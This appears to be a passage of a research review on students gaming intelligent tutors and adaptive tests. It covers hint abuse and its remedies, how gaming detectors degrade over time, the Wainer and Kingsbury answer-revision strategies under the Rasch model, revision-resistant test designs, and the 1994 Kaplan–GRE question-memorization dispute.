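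Another approach is for the tutor to comment on how students use help. Education Week (2011) reported on two trials in which half the students used a version of a tutor that encouraged them to use hints more thoughtfully. In one trial, students clicked straight through to the answer in 48% of their help requests with these comments and 70% without them. In the other, the figures were 45% and 60%. Li and colleagues note that a 2011 study of such feedback found no improvement in how well students learned the subject.

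### An animated dog and extra exercises

In 2006, Baker and others added an animated dog named Scooter to a tutoring program. Scooter looked pleased when a student made an effort and upset when the student gamed the program. The program also gave students extra exercises on the material they had gamed their way past.

Vanacore and colleagues report that students who had Scooter gamed less and did better on a later test than students who worked without it. Scooter is therefore one of the few remedies with evidence of better learning as well as less gaming. The extra exercises also remove much of the reason to game, because a student who skips a step by clicking through the hints has to return to it. But students received the dog and the exercises together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

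Tutors did not adopt the approach widely. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have been too intrusive, or that writing extra exercises for a whole year of lessons was too much work. The approach also requires a program that can detect which students are gaming.

### Showing students their own activity

Walonoski tried a gentler method: displaying a running chart of the student's actions on the screen. Correct answers appeared as high green points, hints as yellow points in the middle, and wrong answers and bottom-out hints in red. A student who guessed repeatedly soon had a long row of red points that a passing teacher could quickly recognise. Walonoski hoped that students would behave better if they felt watched.

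The program also had pop-up messages asking students to slow down. A student got one after guessing three times in a row on each of three questions, or after taking the bottom-out hint on three questions. Students mostly ignored these messages. They requested another hint right after 88% of the messages about hints, and made another attempt right after 92% of the messages about guessing. More than half of those attempts were wrong.

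Walonoski tested the chart and the messages together by switching them on for some classes that had not had them and off for others that had. Gaming scores fell by about 4.4 points a day where the features were switched on, but they also fell by about 2.8 points a day where the features were switched off. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Scores for guessing dropped almost to zero in both groups, which suggests that something other than the chart and messages had changed.

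The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the messages. Walonoski had planned groups with only one of the two, but teachers liked the chart so much that they asked for it in their own classes. The best argument for the chart may be that teachers find it useful. Vanacore and colleagues point out that neither of the two studies they found on such displays measured learning, and that students might learn to game the display too.

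### Holding back hints and feedback until the end

A more drastic remedy is to remove what students exploit. Vanacore and colleagues analysed a randomised trial that tested this with 779 students from nine schools. All worked through the same 218 algebra problems in nine half-hour sessions.

Half of the students could ask for three hints on each problem, the last of which gave the solution. They learned at once whether an answer was right and could keep trying until it was. The other half got one try per problem and no hints until the end of each problem set, when they saw their results and could go back and ask for hints.

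This creates a difficulty for the analysis, since nobody can observe how much the second group would have gamed if they had been given hints. The researchers estimated it. They used the first group to work out how gaming relates to earlier test scores, attitudes to mathematics and other traits, and then used that relationship to predict each student's tendency to game, $\alpha$, in the second group. Because a coin toss had decided who went into which group, the same relationship should hold in both. The estimated benefit of having immediate help was

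$$\text{benefit} = 0.06 - 0.11\,\alpha$$

standard deviations on the final algebra test. For the quarter of students least inclined to game, whose average $\alpha$ was −1.05, this comes to 0.18. For the quarter most inclined to game, with an average of 0.76, it comes to −0.02. The researchers put the probability that the benefit really does shrink as gaming increases at 93%.

They conclude that students who game the software may do better with delayed help. But the estimate of −0.02 is so close to zero that it is more cautious to conclude that immediate help makes no difference to these students.

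The trial also suggests that gaming itself is only part of the reason these students learn less. Among otherwise similar students, the model predicts a gap between the most and least gaming-prone quarters of about 0.87 standard deviations with immediate help and about 0.67 without it. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the least gaming-prone students doing worse. If clicking through hints and guessing were the whole problem, removing the opportunity should have helped the most gaming-prone students much more than it did.

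Vanacore and colleagues suggest turning off a student's immediate help only while the software detects that student gaming. Other students would keep it, but the researchers warn that losing help could frustrate the students affected. Nobody has tested this approach in this trial.

### Turning the work into a game

Software designers have also tried to make the exercises enjoyable enough that students won't want to skip them. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* compared two such versions and found that one improved learning regardless of how inclined students were to exploit the software, while the other harmed the learning of those who were inclined to. Points, levels and similar features therefore don't reliably help these students, and a designer would have to test each game with them.

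### Changing several rules at once

Kupei estimates mastery much as the example above does. It checks the estimate after three questions on a concept. If the estimate is above 95%, the student moves on, and if it is below 80%, the practice set ends. If it is in between, the student gets two more questions.

Students gamed the platform in two ways. Some answered at random until questions repeated. Others opened a practice set to see the questions, quit to find the answers elsewhere, and returned within ten minutes to type them in. This second group got the questions right on the first recorded try, so the mastery estimate treated them as if they knew the material.

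Li and colleagues made several changes at once. The new version limited students to three practice sets, or 15 problems, on a topic per day, and made them wait 36 hours before returning to it. A message warned students who had done badly that they were about to use their last chance of the day. Students who had answered too quickly and failed to reach basic mastery had to watch a video or read notes before continuing.

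The researchers then compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it, for 343 students of mathematics and 345 students of English. The table gives the average frequency of gaming per student.

| Type of gaming | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting to look up answers | 0.085 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Answering at random until questions repeat | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
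| Both | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.211 | 0.157 |

Total gaming fell by about half in mathematics and a quarter in English. Quitting to look up answers fell significantly in both subjects. Random answering did not fall significantly in either, although in English it fell more than quitting did. Students showed no sign of switching from one method to the other.

Students also spent more time on the second practice set. In mathematics, the average time per question rose from 80 to 117 seconds. Students got more answers right, and the improvement was largest among those who had gamed the software before the change.

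These results are encouraging but inconclusive. No separate group kept the old version, so the students might have improved anyway as they got used to the material. They had also become more accurate in the first practice set, before most of the new rules could affect them. The study included no test outside the platform. Students can also leave a compulsory video running and do something else.

For students who wait for questions to repeat, Li and colleagues propose adding so many questions that going through them all is impractical. Tutors built on language models could in principle write new questions indefinitely. But all the experiments described above used fixed problems and prepared hints, so their results may not carry over to a tutor that a student can ask for the answer in many different ways.

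### Detectors and how they age

Remedies aimed only at students who game depend on a program that can recognise gaming. To build one, researchers usually have people read short clips from activity logs and mark those that show gaming. An algorithm then looks for patterns in details such as the time each action took, the number of errors and the student's estimated mastery. Some researchers write the rules by hand instead.

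Schools may use a detector for years while the tutor changes. To test the effect of such changes, Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on data from 2005, when MATHia was still called Cognitive Tutor, and applied them to data from 2021. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen gaming clip above a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

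| Type of detector | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The performance of the decision tree, the simplest of the four, hardly changed. The random forest, which had been the best detector on data from a single period, did no better than chance on the newer data. The neural network and XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, did worse than chance, so they tended to rate honest clips as more likely to show gaming than clips that did show it.

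A likely reason is that the same behaviour looked different in the logs by 2021. The older XGBoost detector relied heavily on how the tutor had classified each answer, for example as a common mistake or an unusual one. Over the years, the developers expanded the set of mistakes the program recognised and changed how it treated hints. The decision tree used a wider range of clues. Levin and colleagues couldn't establish which changes caused the failures. The new sample contained only 31 gaming clips, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the failures were large enough to be statistically significant.

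Because of this risk, Vanacore and colleagues chose a detector with handwritten rules, which had already worked on more than one tutoring system. A school that uses a more complex detector would need to check it against newly labelled clips whenever the software changes.

Gaming is rare, so even a new detector can look much better than it is. Walonoski's detector classified about 96% of observations correctly, but it recognised only 19% of the gaming and flagged about 2% of honest work. In a thousand observations, including 22 of gaming, it would raise about 24 alarms, around 20 of them false. A tutor that withheld hints after each alarm would mostly withhold them from students who were working honestly.

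## Test takers who read the difficulty of the next question

Students gain little by failing on purpose in a mastery-learning tutor. An adaptive test, however, follows a wrong answer with an easier question, and examinees can try to exploit this in two ways. They can answer wrongly on purpose to get a series of easy questions, then correct their answers at the end. Or they can answer honestly and, when a question seems easier than the one before, go back and change the earlier answer. Both strategies require a test that lets people change their answers, and their success depends on how the test chooses questions and computes scores.

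### How an adaptive test measures ability

The simplest model behind adaptive tests is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each examinee an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the examinee's ability and the question's difficulty, both measured in logits. According to Linacre's *Computer-Adaptive Testing* (2000), an examinee has a 50% chance on a question at their own level and a 75% chance on one that is 1.1 logits easier. Some tests use models with extra numbers for each question, such as the chance of guessing the answer.

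To choose a question, the program needs to know how much the answer would reveal about $\theta$. Let $x$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the answer's probability changes with $\theta$ at the rate $x - p$. A right answer therefore pushes the estimate up in proportion to $1-p$, and a wrong answer pushes it down in proportion to $p$. The variance of this push is the question's Fisher information:

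$$I = p(1-p).$$

A question gives the most information, 0.25, when $p$, the examinee's chance of answering it correctly, is one half. If the chance is 90%, a right answer hardly changes the estimate of ability, and a wrong answer would change it a lot but is unlikely. The information is only 0.09, so it takes almost three such questions to learn as much as from one with even odds. Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015), in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision*, describe the standard rule that follows, which is to choose the question whose difficulty equals the current estimate of ability.

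A test can miss this target slightly without needing many more questions. Linacre describes a test for nursing students that began with questions they had about a 62% chance of answering correctly, to give them some early success. With questions they had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the test would have needed only 6% fewer questions for the same precision.

To estimate ability, programs commonly use the maximum likelihood estimate, the ability that makes the answers so far most probable. Under the Rasch model, it is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number:

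$$\sum_i p_i(\hat\theta) = \sum_i x_i.$$

The score doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so if an examinee changes an answer at the end, the program can compute the score as if that had been the answer all along. But the program has already chosen the later questions using the original answer.

Linacre also gives a simple rule by Benjamin Wright that shows how the questions move. After question number $L$, the next difficulty goes up by $2/L$ for a right answer and down by $2/L$ for a wrong one. Suppose the test starts at 0 and always has a question of exactly the right difficulty:

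| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Next difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | Wrong | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | Right | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.67 | Right | 2.17 |
| 5 | 2.17 | Wrong | 1.77 |

Wright's rule estimates ability as the average difficulty of the questions plus the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Here that is 1.37 + ln(3/2), or 1.77. The standard error is still large, at 0.91 logits. After 30 questions with half the answers right, it would be 0.37.

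The steps shrink quickly. After the 20th question, the difficulty moves by only 0.1 logits, which changes a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 52% or 48%. An examinee would have great trouble noticing that.

### Failing on purpose

Wainer (1993), in *Some Practical Considerations When Converting a Linearly Administered Test*, described the strategy of deliberately answering wrongly and correcting the answers later. It isn't obvious why this should work, since the scoring accounts for question difficulty and in theory should give an examinee about the same estimate from easy questions as from hard ones.

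Very easy questions provide little information about a capable examinee's ability. Suppose someone with an ability of 1 has received 30 questions, each with a difficulty of −3. This examinee has a 98.2% chance of getting each one right and a 58% chance of getting all 30 right. A perfect record has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, because a higher ability always makes it more probable. The test still has to assign some value, and if it assigns the highest one on the scale, the examinee gains a great deal.

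With one mistake, however, the estimate is −3 + ln 29, or 0.37, well below the examinee's real ability. With two mistakes, it is −0.36. The strategy is therefore a gamble. At this ability, the standard error of the estimate is 1.37 logits, nearly four times what it would be with 30 well-matched questions.

Bayesian scoring can remove the gain from a perfect record on these questions. It combines the answers with a prior, often a bell curve centered on the average examinee. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after a perfect record is only 0.71, so the examinee with an ability of 1 would get an estimate below that ability even with every answer right.

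Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, found that the Wainer strategy inflated some scores and lowered others in simulated and live tests. The result depended on the examinee's ability, the precision of the estimate, how well the examinee carried out the strategy, and whether the test used maximum likelihood or Bayesian scoring. According to Papanastasiou (2001), in *A 'Rearrangement Procedure' for Administering Adaptive Tests When Review Options Are Permitted*, the standard error under maximum likelihood could reach six times that of an honest test.

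The purpose of the test also mattered, as the same 30 easy questions show. Suppose the pass mark is 0 and the examinee's ability is −1. On an honest test with well-matched questions, they would pass well under 1% of the time. On the easy questions, they would pass if they made at most one mistake, which has a probability of about 11%. An examinee who expects to fail anyway therefore has little to lose by gambling on the easy questions, even though the gamble usually fails.

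### Who gains from easy questions

Researchers disagree about which examinees gain from the Wainer strategy. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered an examinee who deliberately answers all 30 questions wrong and then corrects them. They found that high-ability examinees always lose, while lower-ability examinees can gain at most 0.2 logits. One slip usually lowers the score by more than that. An examinee who accidentally ends the test before correcting the answers could lose 8 logits or more.

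Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found nearly the opposite when they simulated 10,000 examinees taking a 30-question test. High-ability examinees tended to gain and low-ability ones tended to lose. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two studies scored perfect records. Cui and colleagues gave every perfect record a score of 3.5, however easy the questions, while Gershon and Bergstrom's examinees got only a modest score for answering easy questions correctly.

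Cui and colleagues also simulated examinees who answered at random before correcting their answers. The table shows the results, in standard deviations of ability, when examinees could change any answer and when they took an ordinary test that allowed no changes.

| Strategy | Correlation between score and ability | Typical error | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, no changes | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
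| Kingsbury strategy | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Wainer strategy | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Random answers, then corrections | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The Wainer strategy raised scores by 0.13 on average, but the typical error was more than six times as large, so an individual examinee could not count on a gain. Random answers did at least as well and are much easier to give. To be sure of choosing a wrong answer, an examinee has to work out the right one, which takes time they will need for the corrections.

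At least one real candidate has tried something similar. *A Review of CAT Review* (Sekula-Wacura, 2000) examined three years of adaptive certification exams for US laboratory staff, in which candidates could change their answers after the last of 100 questions. Of 29,293 candidates, 99% changed 25 answers or fewer. Eight changed more than half their answers and moved their ability estimate by more than four standard errors.

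Sekula-Wacura then looked at detailed records for several candidates with extreme changes. One chose answer 1 for every question, too quickly to have read the questions, and then took the test properly during the review. The candidate's correct answers on the first 20 questions rose from 3 before the review to 14 afterwards. The record doesn't show how the candidate would have done on an honest test, so we can't tell whether they gained anything.

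### Changing an answer after an easier question

In the other strategy, if question 12 seems easier than question 11, the examinee concludes that the answer to question 11 was wrong and changes it. This requires no deliberate mistakes. Papanastasiou credits Green and others with noticing in 1984 that the difficulty of the next question is a clue to whether the last answer was right. Kingsbury developed this into a strategy in 1996.

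This helps only if the clue is very reliable. Suppose each question has four options and half the examinee's answers are wrong, as expected on a test that aims for even odds. Suppose also that the test always gives an easier question after a wrong answer and a harder one after a right answer, and that the examinee correctly judges which it is with probability $q$.

When the next question seems easier, the last answer is wrong with probability $q$. If it is wrong, a random choice among the other three options is right one time in three. Changing the answer therefore succeeds with probability $q/3$, while keeping it succeeds with probability $1-q$. Changing is better only if

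$$\frac{q}{3} > 1-q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.75.$$

At $q = 0.6$, each change reduces the examinee's number of right answers by 0.2 on average, or by three over a 30-question test with about 15 changes. Even a perfect judge of difficulty would correct only a third of the wrong answers, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal which other option is right.

Partial knowledge can make the strategy more useful. Let $w$ be the chance that the answer was wrong, before the examinee sees the next question, and let $s$ be the chance of then picking the right option if it was. Changing pays if

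$$w\,q\,s > (1-w)(1-q).$$

| The examinee's situation | Chance that the answer was wrong, $w$ | Chance of then picking the right option, $s$ | Accuracy needed, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure of the answer, no idea about the others | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.92 |
| Average answer, no idea about the others | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Average answer, can rule out one of the others | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Torn between two options | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
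| Blind guess among four options | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.50 |

For a pure guess, any judgment better than chance helps, since the examinee had no good reason to prefer the original answer. But the gain is small: with $q = 0.6$, an examinee adds 0.05 right answers per blind guess, or 0.4 over eight guesses. An examinee torn between two options gains 0.1 per question. The strategy does the most harm when the clue leads an examinee to abandon an answer they had good reason to choose.

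### How well people judge difficulty

Wise and colleagues (1999), in *Examinee judgments of changes in item difficulty*, tested whether people have the skill this strategy needs. Groups of 77 and 62 undergraduates (sample sizes from the 1997 conference version, *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty*) judged the difficulty of questions, and neither group was very good at it.

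According to Papanastasiou's account of the work, students who compared pairs of questions without solving them did no better than chance at picking the harder one. They did slightly better when they had to solve the questions one at a time, as in a real test. The most capable students judged difficulty best, although they had the fewest weak areas to hide.

In a third study, with 243 statistics students, Wise and colleagues compared two versions of the strategy. Applying it only to guessed answers, as Kingsbury had proposed, led to a small average gain, while applying it to every pair of consecutive questions led to an average loss. The calculation above predicts this pattern for anyone whose judgments are only a little better than chance, because the clue is then worth following after a guess but not after an answer based on knowledge.

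### Teaching people the strategy

Examinees might do better if someone taught them how the test works. Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002), in *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, tried this with live adaptive vocabulary tests. They randomly assigned examinees to learn one of two strategies based on difficulty, or neither. Some examinees could review their answers only after the last question, while others could review them within successive blocks.

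Examinees who had learned no strategy improved their scores significantly more during review than those who had. Vispoel and colleagues attribute the strategies' disappointing results largely to mistakes in judging which question was harder. The trained examinees understood reasonably well how the test selected questions, but they could not judge the difficulty of those questions accurately enough to use that knowledge.

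A later experiment, reported in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers* (Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler, 2005), gave examinees more help and compared six versions of the strategy with ordinary review. The versions differed in when examinees received a prompt to consider changing an answer and in what examinees learned about how consistently the test followed a wrong answer with an easier question.

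In the best version, examinees knew something about this consistency. They were prompted to change an answer only when they were unsure of it and sure of their judgment of difficulty. Changing an answer should help under these conditions, because $w$ and $q$ are both high. But this version brought no average gain, and examinees who reviewed their answers in the usual way did best.

This is strong evidence against the strategy as a practical way to raise scores on such tests, since the examinees had far better guidance than they would in an exam. But an average can hide gains for a few people who judge difficulty unusually well, and vocabulary questions may give different clues from those in other subjects, such as mathematics.

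### Why simulated examinees do better

In Cui and colleagues' simulation, the Kingsbury strategy raised scores slightly, but in the live experiments it did worse than ordinary review. One reason is that the simulated examinees never misjudged difficulty, because the program compared the exact difficulties of consecutive questions and changed an answer whenever the next question was at least 0.5 units easier. Real examinees have to judge difficulty by how hard a question feels, which also depends on whether they know the topic.

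Real tests can make the next question's difficulty an even less reliable clue to whether the last answer was right. Many must cover certain topics and avoid reusing questions too often, so the next question may be easier for reasons unrelated to the last answer. Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, add that tests using Bayesian estimates to select questions change difficulty less drastically than those using maximum likelihood. On such a test, even someone who judges difficulty perfectly would sometimes change a right answer.

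The studies also compared the strategy with different alternatives. Cui and colleagues used a test that allowed no changes. In the live experiments, the comparison group could also review their answers, and ordinary review tends to help. Rereading a question or noticing a mistake gives people better evidence about their answer than the apparent difficulty of the next question does.

This benefit can be modest. In one block of questions on a large US medical licensing exam, examinees changed an average of 0.59 answers from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, according to *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*. In the laboratory exams that Sekula-Wacura studied, 990 candidates went from failing to passing after review, and 310 went from passing to failing. These figures include anyone who used a strategy, but so few candidates made extreme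 changes that most of the changes were probably honest corrections.

Simulations of the Wainer strategy leave out some of its practical risks. A simulated examinee never runs out of time before correcting the answers or ends the test by accident. The live results of Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues varied partly because examinees differed in how well they could carry out the strategy.

Most adaptive tests prevent both strategies by not letting examinees return to earlier questions, although researchers have proposed designs that allow limited changes. Wise and Kingsbury wrote in 2000 that virtually no adaptive test in regular use allowed review, and *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (2026) still describes these tests as not letting examinees revise answers. The ban also stops honest examinees from correcting an answer when they misread the question, and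 a mistake early in the test can affect which questions they get next.

Letting students review their answers does little damage to the measurement if they do it honestly. Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright (1992), in *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, randomly assigned 220 students to a test that let them change answers at the end. Their ability estimates before and after review correlated at 0.98. Papanastasiou reports that one extra question well matched to a student's ability would have more than made up for the information lost.

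## Test designs that withstand strategic answers

Since honest review reduces precision so little, test designers would like to allow it without helping examinees who answer strategically. Stocking, in *Revising Answers to Items in Computerized Adaptive Tests*, warns that freedom to revise can give examinees control over which questions the test chooses. An examinee can deliberately answer a question wrong, receive easier questions, and later correct the wrong answer. The difficulty of the next question also hints at whether the last answer was right. Designs differ in which of these opportunities they remove and in how much freedom to revise they leave.

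### No review

When a test bans review, an examinee who fails on purpose has to keep the wrong answers, and one who suspects a mistake can't correct it. In the simulation by Cui and colleagues, an ordinary 30-question test without review had a typical error of 0.22 standard deviations of ability, which is the benchmark for designs that allow review.

The benchmark may make the ban look slightly better than it is, because simulated examinees don't get nervous. Cui and colleagues cite surveys in which examinees named the ban as one of the main drawbacks of adaptive tests, and research suggesting that the anxiety it causes makes scores less accurate.

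### Review within blocks

In 1997, Stocking compared three ways of allowing limited review. Examinees could change a limited number of answers at the end of the test, change any answer within the current section, or change answers only within a set of questions about the same passage or other shared material. The last two kept scores fair and accurate even when simulated examinees revised in the most damaging way. According to Cui and colleagues, the first did not withstand the Wainer strategy of answering wrongly on purpose and correcting the answers later.

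Sections, or blocks, work because the examinee has to correct the wrong answers before moving on. Wright's rule, which lowers the difficulty by $2/L$ after a wrong answer to question $L$, shows the effect. On a 30-question test without blocks, an examinee who gets everything wrong on purpose would bring the difficulty down by 7.9 logits by the last question. With blocks of five, failing questions 6 to 10 lowers it by

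$$\frac{2}{6}+\frac{2}{7}+\frac{2}{8}+\frac{2}{9} \approx 1.1$$

logits by question 10. The examinee then corrects the answers, and question 11 comes from a level that fits the corrected record. A question that is 1.1 logits too easy still gives three quarters of the information of a well-matched one. In the last block, the same trick lowers the difficulty by only 0.3 logits. The first block still allows a drop of 4.2 logits, but it has only five questions.

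Cui and colleagues simulated blocks of three sizes and Papanastasiou's rearrangement procedure. That procedure allows up to five changes at the end and excludes from the score some of the questions that followed a changed answer, because the program chose them using the old answer. The table shows how the Wainer strategy fared under each design.

| What examinees could change | Correlation between score and ability | Typical error | Average inflation |
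|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer, at the end | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Five answers, with rearrangement | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Answers within 2 blocks of 15 | 0.94 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Answers within 3 blocks of 10 | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Answers within 6 blocks of 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

With six blocks, the strategy does hardly any damage. But examinees can still compare neighbouring questions within a block. The Kingsbury strategy of changing an answer when the next question seems easier raised scores by the same small amount, 0.05, under every design.

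Dividing a test into more blocks also gives test-takers less freedom to revise their answers, and with one question per block they could not return to earlier questions at all. Cui and colleagues still prefer blocks to rearrangement, which is more complicated to run and allows fewer changes. In simulations by Papanastasiou, rearrangement reduced bias under maximum likelihood scoring but not under Bayesian scoring.

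### The item pocket

*Extension of the Item Pocket Method Allowing for Response Review and Revision* (Jensen, 2017) describes a different compromise, which K. T. Han proposed in 2013. The examinee can put a few questions in a "pocket" and return to them during the test. While a question is in the pocket, the program ignores it when estimating ability and choosing the next question. A wrong answer to it therefore can't make later questions easier, and the examinee can't use the next question's difficulty to tell whether the answer was right.

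In Han's simulations, precision did not fall substantially. Jensen extended the method to questions with partial credit, using tests of 15 or 20 questions and pockets that held two, three or four. Precision was similar whether examinees had to answer the pocketed questions at the end or the program ignored any left in the pocket. Larger pockets improved precision.

*The Research of Reviewable CD-CAT* warns, however, that too large a pocket leads to comparatively large errors. The two findings may be compatible, because Jensen's largest pocket held only four questions. The more questions an examinee sets aside, the fewer answers the program has to help it choose the next question.

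The pocket alone doesn't stop every strategy either. *The Block Item Pocket Method to Allow Item Review in CAT* (Lin, Chen and Xin, 2015) divided a 30-question test into blocks and let examinees use a pocket within each. When simulated examinees used a version of the Wainer strategy, this design was far more precise than a single pocket at all ability levels. As the number of blocks increased, precision came closer to that of a test without review.

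### Tests that adapt only between modules

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence of Intersectional Routing Modules between Dimensions on Measurement Precision* that a multistage test adapts by module instead of by question. Typically, everyone starts with the same module, and their results determine which one comes next. The digital SAT is a multistage test.

The questions in a module don't depend on the examinee's answers within that module, so their difficulty doesn't reveal whether those answers are correct. Deliberate mistakes also have no effect if the examinee corrects them before the module ends. The only strategy left is to leave wrong answers in the first module to get an easier second one, but on the SAT those wrong answers lower the score.

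The drawback is that the first module suits some examinees better than others. Suppose all its questions have a difficulty of 0, which is ideal for someone with an ability of 0. Someone with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering each one correctly, and their answers provide only 42% as much information as answers to well-matched questions would. Real modules mix easier and harder questions, which spreads the loss of information more evenly across examinees.

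Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, considers multistage tests a reasonable choice for sorting people into a few categories. Tests that adapt after every question are usually better for producing reliable scores across a wide range of ability, but Wang and colleagues report that some testing programs have stopped using them because examinees couldn't revise their answers.

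### Scoring every answer, including the ones taken back

The designs above limit what examinees can change or when the test adapts. Wang and colleagues instead let examinees revise earlier answers at any time, but the program keeps every answer and uses all of them to estimate ability.

This requires a model of which option an examinee will choose, as well as whether the answer will be right. In the nominal response model, the probability that someone with ability $\theta$ picks option $k$ is

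$$p_k(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_h e^{a_h\theta + c_h}},$$

where the test maker estimates $a_k$ and $c_k$ for each option in advance. If the examinee later changes the answer, the model rules out the options already tried and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. With $m$ options, the examinee can revise a question up to $m-2$ times. One more change would leave only one option, so it would reveal nothing.

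Suppose a question has four options. A strong examinee picks the right one with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. For a weaker examinee, these figures are 0.4 and 0.2. The last column shows the probability of each record for the strong examinee divided by its probability for the weaker one.

| Record | Strong examinee | Weaker examinee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
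| A particular wrong option, then right | 0.1 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.078 | 0.2 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| A particular wrong option, no change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A corrected answer therefore earns partial credit. An examinee who fails on purpose would probably get a lower score, because the deliberate mistakes still count. The rule also lowers the score of an honest examinee who misreads a question.

Wang and colleagues prove that the ability estimate is consistent, meaning it converges on the examinee's true ability as the number of questions grows without limit. This holds for any question-selection rule, no matter which answers the examinee revises or when.

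The proof compares each answer with what the model predicts for someone of the examinee's true ability, given the options that remain. The differences average out to zero, and choosing what to revise can't shift that average because the examinee makes the choice before giving the new answer. Every new question adds at least a minimum amount of information, so chance errors matter less as the test goes on.

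The proof covers "any revision strategy" only if every answer, first or revised, follows the model at the examinee's true ability. Examinees can use the difficulty of the next question to decide which answers to revise, as long as the new answers still follow the model, but the proof doesn't cover examinees who answer wrongly on purpose. It also shows only that the estimate converges in the long run, which guarantees nothing about an exam with 30 questions.

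In simulations of a 50-question test with three options per question, revision generally reduced error slightly. When examinees revised 26 answers on average, the typical error was lower at all seven ability levels than without revision, falling from 0.077 to 0.070 at an ability of 1, for example. These simulated examinees always answered according to the model, so each revision just gave the program more data. *Statistical Foundations for Computerized Adaptive Testing with Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2019) later extended the method to other models, including some that record only whether an answer is right, and simulated different test-taking strategies.

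### What real examinees do with the chance to review

The experiment by Lunz and colleagues shows how people use review when they have little reason to cheat. The 220 students who could change answers at the end answered an average of 96 questions and changed an average of two answers. Eighty-five of them changed nothing. Among the other 135, the ability estimate rose for 71, fell for 30 and stayed the same for 34.

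On average, review raised the estimate by only 0.03 logits. Three students went from failing to passing, but all three were so close to the pass mark that the test couldn't classify them with confidence before or after review.

Another 492 students took the test without review, and their scores were 0.08 logits lower than the review group's final scores. Changed answers account for less than half of this gap. Lunz and colleagues suggest that students in the review group may have felt more confident because they knew they could return to a question, but the rest of the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The test was practice for a certification exam, and students might review differently when their careers depend on the result.

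People also tend to gain from changing answers on exams with fixed questions. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, 79 students changed about 5% of their answers. For the average student who changed any, 48% of the changes were from wrong to right and 22% from right to wrong.

### When examinees share questions

A test can withstand every strategy of a single examinee and still be vulnerable to a group that shares questions. Suppose a test starts everyone at the same ability estimate and always picks the most informative question. Everyone then gets the same first question. The second depends only on whether the first answer was right, so there are at most two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on. However large the question bank is, the first five questions come from a set of at most 31. Examinees can memorize these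 and pass them on, and a correct answer learned that way is not evidence of ability.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran into this problem with the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. The paper version had new questions each time, but ETS offered it only four times a year. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the adaptive computer version was available almost every day and reused questions. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," said Nancy Cole, the president of ETS.

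In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 people to take the computer version in nine cities and memorize as many questions as they could. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, Kaplan said that the same questions came up often enough for it to reconstruct much of the test. Kaplan showed ETS parts of 200 questions.

ETS suspended the computer test until January 3, although it had no evidence that any student had cheated this way (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). It also sued Kaplan. Viadero (1998) reports that Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again.

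The test was vulnerable even if nobody had exploited the weakness. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, published by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, Cole acknowledged in testimony in the case that in November 1994 one or two people with good memories could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage. ETS responded by planning more question pools and hundreds of additional questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995).

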